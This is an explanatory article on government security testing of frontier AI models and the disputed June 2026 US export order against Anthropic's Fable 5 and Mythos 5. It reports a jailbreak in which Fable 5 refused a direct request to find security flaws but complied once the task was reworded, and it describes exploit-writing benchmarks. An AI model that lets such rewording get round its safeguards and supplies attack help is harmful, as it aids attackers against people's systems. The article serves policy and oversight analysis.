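# Government security evaluations of AI models: standards of evidence and predictable legal procedure

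## What is a government security evaluation of an AI model?

A government security evaluation of an AI model is a test that a public agency runs or commissions to find out whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or building a biological weapon, and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The tests mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their day. In the United States, two bodies do much of this work: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's codebreaking and electronic spying service. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models.

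In June 2026 the US government, citing a security concern, restricted two models that the AI company Anthropic was already selling, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It later lifted the restrictions, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The dispute raised the still open question of what a government must show, and to whom, before it restricts a model. The answer depends partly on what a test can establish and partly on rules about evidence and fair procedure that are far older than AI.

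### Why the matter became urgent in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it could write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

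In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser to exploit. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, had produced two in several hundred attempts. In May, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named the ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for Mythos Preview's restricted release.

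Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a developer may learn of a dangerous capability only by testing a model it has already built. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details, and outsiders could check little of its account. The researchers conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. A government without its own testing programme would have had to rely on the seller's description of its product.

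Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) pressed that point, arguing that "private companies should not get to decide who is prepared". Scale AI builds evaluations and has worked with CAISI on them, so it stands to gain from more testing, but its complaint had a factual basis, since Anthropic alone had chosen who got early access. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by 4 May the White House was considering safety reviews of new models. One of Axios' sources said that part of this work had begun before Mythos, so the model seems to have sped up an existing plan.

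### From access to decision

An evaluation begins with access to the model, ideally before its public release. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent institute, NIST, developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. They do this because, if a model refuses to help with an attack, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.

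Officials use "access" loosely. Defense One pointed out that the NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or obtain one to test the security of classified networks. An agency can do any of these without judging whether the model is safe to sell.

Tests of dangerous capabilities come next. Britain's AI Security Institute published a full example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its staff first gave the model "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which it must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden marker. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

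Such exercises test skills one at a time, but a real attack combines many. The institute therefore built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

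These scores depend on the test conditions and the version of the model. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at the cap. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An official who relied on the April figures in mid-May would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

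Evaluators test the safeguards separately, leaving the protections on and looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Earlier work between Anthropic and CAISI found several jailbreaks, and Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The findings did not lead to a restriction on the model.

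The evaluators then report their findings. The developer needs them to fix the model, and other agencies need them to prepare. The public may get nothing. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that CAISI's early agreements with companies did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In June 2026 a senator wrote about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If such an order existed, it did not end all publication. The evaluations that NIST lists include one of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Because that model is foreign, its evaluation does not show how much CAISI will publish about American ones.

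Finally, someone decides what to do, often someone other than the tester. In May 2026 officials were not using the CAISI reviews to block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, so a developer could read the findings and release the model anyway. The developer of Mythos Preview chose to restrict it, whereas in June the government imposed a restriction.

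### Capability, risk and legal power

A high test score shows what a model can do under the conditions of that test. Estimating how much risk the model adds to the world requires further evidence, and determining what the law lets a government do about that risk requires a separate legal argument.

The British results illustrate the difference between capability and risk. The simulated networks had no human defenders or defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way into the network. It did not say with certainty that the model could attack well-defended ones.

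Risk also depends on uplift, the ability a model gives a user beyond what other available tools already give. SecureWorld noted that weaker, widely available models can already find some software flaws about as reliably as the famous ones. If so, taking a single model off the market removes less danger than its test scores suggest. But Carlini and colleagues described Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who set Mythos Preview to work overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The uplift for those engineers was large, at least compared with working alone. Defenders gain from the same ability, so a full estimate of risk would have to weigh the flaws they fix against the attacks the model makes easier.

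Neither finding gives a government legal power to restrict a model. CAISI could judge a model extremely dangerous and still be unable to stop its sale, because it works by voluntary agreement. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to set up a voluntary testing system. Its text, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing of new models. A government that wants to restrict a model must therefore rely on another law, which may require much more or much less proof than a test supplies.

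### Who tests in the United States

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It signed its first company agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest ways to make those models safer.

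The Trump administration re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. The Department of Commerce told it to lead unclassified evaluations and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the wording of its mandate is almost unchanged.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives. NIST said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations led a company to change or delay a model, so the figure is better evidence of CAISI's access to models than of its influence on companies.

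CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which started in November 2024 with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST. The taskforce's subjects range from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, MeriTalk reported when it formed. CAISI also draws on outside organisations, including the evaluation group METR, the research institute RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

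CAISI's position is nonetheless fragile. SecureWorld observed that it lacks permanent legal standing. Its appointed director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days. White House officials had objected to his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was already in dispute. An evaluator in that position will have trouble persuading either side that its findings are impartial.

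The NSA seeks access to the same models for a different purpose. In late April 2026, both it and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department by then disagreed about who should run the tests. The June order had the NSA's director decide which models pass a classified threshold for hacking ability. In August, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models", without naming the companies.

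Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the NSA was also using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to assess the model's ability to find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA therefore wants to use a model whose dangers it also judges, which gives it unusual expertise and a stake in the outcome.

### Burden of proof, standard of proof and due process

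Suppose a city wants to revoke a restaurant's licence because several customers fell ill. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is not strong enough. The city normally has this burden, so the restaurant keeps its licence if nobody can tell whether its kitchen or a virus going around made the customers sick.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker may act. To revoke the licence, the city would typically have to show that the kitchen was more likely than not to blame. To convict the owner of a crime over the same meal, a prosecutor would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An inspection report that is strong enough to revoke the licence could therefore fall well short of what a conviction requires.

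Due process is the fair procedure a government owes people before it takes something from them. For example, a city that wants to close a restaurant's kitchen must tell the owner what it alleges and on what evidence, and let the owner answer at a hearing before someone impartial. In an emergency, the city can often close the kitchen at once and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

The British tests of Mythos Preview show how these rules can determine whether a model is sold. The results clearly support the claim that the model could attack a small, poorly defended network, but they do not make it more likely than not that it could break into a well-guarded bank. On this evidence, the model would stay on sale if a government had to prove the claim about the bank before restricting it, but would be kept off the market if the developer had to disprove that claim.

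Secrecy makes fair procedure harder here than in the restaurant case, because a company cannot answer evidence it has not seen, and testers have good reason not to circulate methods of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but asks the government to state openly which kinds of capability bring a model under the June order's testing system and what standard of evidence applies. The White House finalised the framework for that system in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

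## What evidence lay behind the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The US government has not published the evidence behind the order. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and a security expert who read the research report that started the dispute. Their accounts mostly agree on the dates but disagree about how dangerous the problem was and whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix it.

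### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software. Fable 5 was for general use, so it had much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

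A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the launch several times beforehand and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

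*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

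That week, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios, which did not name them or describe what they reported.

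Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day talking with Anthropic and had failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 pm call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued with officials in a series of tense calls, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). President Trump approved the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

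At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies a company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. Lutnick based his on a 2018 export-control law. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model. This applied even inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

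Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm, just over a day after Jassy's call with Bessent.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Few outsiders have read the Amazon report. Anthropic privately shared it with Katie Moussouris, who specializes in handling software flaws, runs Luta Security, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

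By her account, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model, on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when they reworded the task. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

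Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Moussouris may have been describing the same output, since testing a repair often means trying to trigger the flaw. A defender needs such a script to confirm that the repair holds, but an attacker could use it as a starting point for an attack. People who read the same report could therefore honestly disagree about whether it described a security failure.

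On 12 June Anthropic described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration of the technique as "previously known". A model may recognise a catalogued flaw from its training data, but it has to analyse the code to find one that a researcher has just planted. If Moussouris described the report correctly, some of the flaws in it were planted, so finding them took more than recalling published facts, though it could still have been easy.

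### The administration's case

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", he said, and hoped to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

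Sacks presented all this as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside the government, so the main public statement of the government's evidence is at least partly second-hand. He gave no technical details that would let a reader judge the bypass.

The argument is still stronger than Anthropic's supporters tended to admit, because it does not depend on the flaws used in Amazon's test being serious. If only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities, a gap in them is dangerous because of what else an attacker might gain through it. A test on easy flaws may reveal the gap without showing how far it extends. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose this kind of threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. On that view, jailbreaking a weaker model matters less because it gives an attacker less capability.

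The warning also carried some weight because it came from Amazon, which stood to lose if the government pulled Anthropic's best product from the market. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. But Jassy was worried about every company's models, and that supports a general concern about frontier AI at least as well as it supports an order against one firm.

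Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing it as isolated, "this would have never happened". According to a summary by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Politico reported that Amodei's arguments did not sway officials because they felt they had "proof".

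Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters account that Dawn carried. Bloomberg also saw a copy and reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both reports can be accurate if Lutnick named the danger but offered no facts to support it. Amazon's finding alone could not support the letter's concern about who might use the models, because it was about what a user could get from Fable 5.

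A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, gave another version of this Semafor story, in which the suspected group had used the jailbreak that Amazon found.

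A group that had gained access to Mythos would not have needed a jailbreak for Fable 5, and better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have kept it out. Semafor could not establish why the government suspected such access or what evidence it had. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access when it discussed the jailbreak, and that the company blocks use of its products from inside China.

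### Anthropic's reply

On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, one that works in specific cases. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a small number of minor flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, which would have unlocked a wide range of hacking help.

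Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. It suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and had said so when it released Fable 5. It had aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and to catch the rest by monitoring use. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a fair process set out in statute.

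In the same statement as its complaint about verbal evidence, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It had therefore probably seen Amazon's technical findings, but it had to guess whether the government had other evidence and why officials thought the findings showed a threat to national security. That is a narrower complaint than having seen no evidence, but still a serious one for a company with hours to respond.

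The two sides' accounts of the alleged refusal differ less than their language suggests. Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale through Friday afternoon, after the government had asked it to stop. It defended that choice but disputes that it had fair warning. It is less clear whether Amodei "refused to fix" the bypass, because an engineering fix was hardly possible in 90 minutes. Withdrawing the model was the only step Anthropic could certainly have taken in that time.

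Dawn reported that more than 80 security professionals, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross by 14 June. The signatories, who later numbered more than 150, asked the administration to lift the restrictions and re-examine the analysis behind them.

Moussouris, who signed, set out the technical argument most fully in the Luta Security article. Defenders routinely find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. In her view, no one could remove the behaviour described in the report without making the model less useful for that work. She also expected foreign and open-weight models, which export controls cannot reach, to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months.

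Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report. Their letter is good evidence of what experienced defenders think about restricting such tools, but it adds little about what Amazon found. Moussouris had read the report, but at Anthropic's request, and her company sells services for managing software flaws.

Some critics doubted that security was the real motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. But Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's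 open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its reasons. These doubts don't show whether the bypass was dangerous, but they give outsiders a reason to want to see the evidence.

### What later tests found

Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested other models on the flaws from the Amazon report and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5*. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

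If these results are right, the Amazon report showed no uplift, since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But strong and weak models will both find a simple flaw, so the results don't show what the technique might have got Fable 5 to do on a harder target.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, proposed a better experiment. It would use unpatched, real-world code in which Mythos found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not exploit. Someone who does not know where the flaw is would attack the code with Fable 5 and the reported technique, and the result would be compared with attempts that use the weaker models. Success with Fable 5 alone would support the administration, while failure with all the models would support Anthropic. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos,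 but the comparisons it described used only the flaws in Amazon's report.

Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks a particular kind of request. The company said the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the figure was based on. The figure also covers only one technique, so it does not measure how often a different jailbreak would succeed.

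The new classifier supports part of each side's argument. It shows that Anthropic could block the behaviour within about two weeks, as the administration had wanted. But it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. In a later article, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

The closest thing to an official technical verdict is Anthropic's statement that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not seem to have published a report on Fable 5 that would confirm this or explain the phrase, although NIST lists one on a Chinese model released four days after the order.

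The order made independent checking harder. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Mowshowitz pointed out that a ban on foreign access shut the institute out. Rozenshtein warned that the controls might also keep Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model when the company needed them to fix it.

### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Talks at the Commerce Department had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, but the talks resumed and continued daily. By then, Anthropic and the government were also working on a common way to judge the severity of jailbreaks.

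On 26 June Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. In a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement carried by DW that the organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

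He withdrew all the controls on 30 June. In the announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion means that a controlled item ends up with someone who should not have it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was again available to a set of American organisations, and the company was still negotiating access for the rest of its Glasswing partners.

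The government attached conditions. In the June letters Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and had agreed to look for and address security problems proactively, according to Axios and DW. Anthropic published a more detailed set of commitments:

- It will give government evaluators early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers.
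- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. The government will also see its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

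Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It did not say which the government had demanded before lifting the controls. Most concern future models and future jailbreaks, and only the new classifier dealt directly with what Amazon had reported.

### Who assessed the risk?

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). A source had already confirmed it to Reuters, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (Arab News, 2026). Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

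When a member asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment is the job of another part of the Commerce Department, and named CAISI. He added that the government independently assesses frontier models.

His answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. By Anthropic's account, CAISI found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI assessed the underlying model's capabilities and the bureau decided that they were too dangerous to spread, whatever the safeguards. But then it would be odd for officials to tell Anthropic that fixing one jailbreak would solve the problem. The timing is also hard to explain. Any assessment that took account of Amazon's finding must have taken about a day at most, and an older one would date from the period when, according to Anthropic's side, the government let the launch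 go ahead.

Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was necessary. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that, after the order, the NSA, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer joined the technical talks on restoring the models. One source in the article said that the talks involved far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally need.

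### Questions without a public answer

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk, the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of those who took part in them, and any tests of whether other models had the same ability. They wanted a reply by 26 June, but no full public reply seems to have followed. In a 3 August letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators were still asking what standards the administration applies. They wrote that the order had cited an "undisclosed" concern, which people later described as a narrow jailbreak finding.

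Amazon's part is also unclear. According to Nolan, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but the sources who spoke to Herrera and Nolan described a chance remark on an unrelated call. If officials commissioned the test, Amazon was doing something close to a government evaluation, and one would expect the government to have kept a record of what it asked for and received.

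No one has said exactly when Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, a gap Fortune (2026) pointed out in the first days of the dispute. The date matters because Anthropic is accused of not taking the finding seriously. Fable 5 came out on Tuesday and Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, so Anthropic had at most about two days to act before the matter reached the Treasury secretary.

The government has not explained why the models were safe to export on 30 June if they had not been on 12 June. A filter against one jailbreak makes Fable 5 harder to misuse, but it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from opening an account. Officials may have relied on Anthropic's promises about future releases or on unpublished information about Chinese access. They may also have concluded that the danger was smaller than they had first thought.

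## Did export-control law authorise the order?

The Commerce Department can use a private letter to make a company apply for export licences, but it is doubtful that the law allowed the June order to cover everyone it did. Export controls apply most clearly when a foreigner obtains a copy of a model. Nearly all users of Fable 5 only sent prompts to a server and read the replies, and Commerce had long held that using American software this way is not an export. No court ruled on the question before the government lifted the controls.

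### From statute to letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American statute on the export of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations under the Act, and these apply to goods, software and "technology", a term that covers technical information. BIS keeps a public list of controlled items, so an exporter can normally look up whether a sale needs a licence.

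An is-informed letter bypasses the list, so the company that receives it may need a licence even for transactions that the published rules allow. The requirement takes effect at once because BIS does not have to propose a rule and collect comments first.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. It has often followed the private letter with a public restriction. In a typical chip case, BIS can identify a physical product, a buyer and a border the product would cross.

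Lutnick's order to Anthropic was far broader. It applied worldwide to every "foreign person", which includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Just Security called that breadth unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identified the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

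According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order covered sending either model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online system. The licence requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Such a threat gives a company a strong reason to comply before questioning the law.

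### The two provisions Lutnick cited

One provision of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This suits a worldwide order fairly well, because the test concerns the technology and not the recipient. Few people would deny that a model able to write exploits is an emerging technology with a bearing on national security.

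The difficulty is procedural. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that they read § 4817 as requiring before it identifies a technology as emerging. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no interagency review was necessary, but he was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which does not settle what § 4817 requires. The government could reply that interim controls would be pointless if Commerce had to complete the full process before imposing them. That argument is reasonable for a few weeks of emergency control but weaker for a control with no end date.

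The other provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied to all foreign nationals, including those from countries the provision does not cover, such as Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the provision an odd choice for such an order, and noted that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

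The government's best answer is probably the risk of diversion. An intelligence officer can open an account from a third country or through a front company, so an order limited to the listed countries would have been easy to evade. However, the same reasoning would let BIS cut off foreign access to almost any online service that a hostile intelligence agency might find useful. It also does little to justify including Anthropic's foreign employees, since the company knew who they were. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

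### Is a prompt and a reply an export?

Neither provision helps the government unless an export, or something the law treats as one, took place. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover the "mere usage" of a model. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) drew a similar distinction between the capability foreign users can access and the technology itself, which stays in the United States. Whether the law covers this access depends on exactly what the users receive.

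Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Sending the weights abroad is much like sending any other controlled technology, and letting a foreign employee in California work on them directly is probably a deemed export.

The Biden administration tried to control model weights through a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations to the control list, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so no general control on weights was being enforced in June 2026.

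A letter could still have imposed an export control on Anthropic's model weights. But because customers never receive the weights, the control would have affected only some of Anthropic's staff, and ordinary users would have kept access to Fable 5.

The model's outputs are a more promising legal basis for the order. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and Rozenshtein pointed out that controlled items include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user a working exploit, the reply might count as controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. This theory also matches what officials said they feared.

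An argument based on the models' outputs does not match the order. Lutnick controlled two models by name and did not specify any outputs or any controlled items they would help develop, as Harvard Law Review noted. Most replies from Fable 5, such as a contract summary or a corrected spreadsheet, would not be controlled under any theory. Rozenshtein concluded that the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous replies. The legal argument would then depend on the disputed evidence about Amazon's jailbreak.

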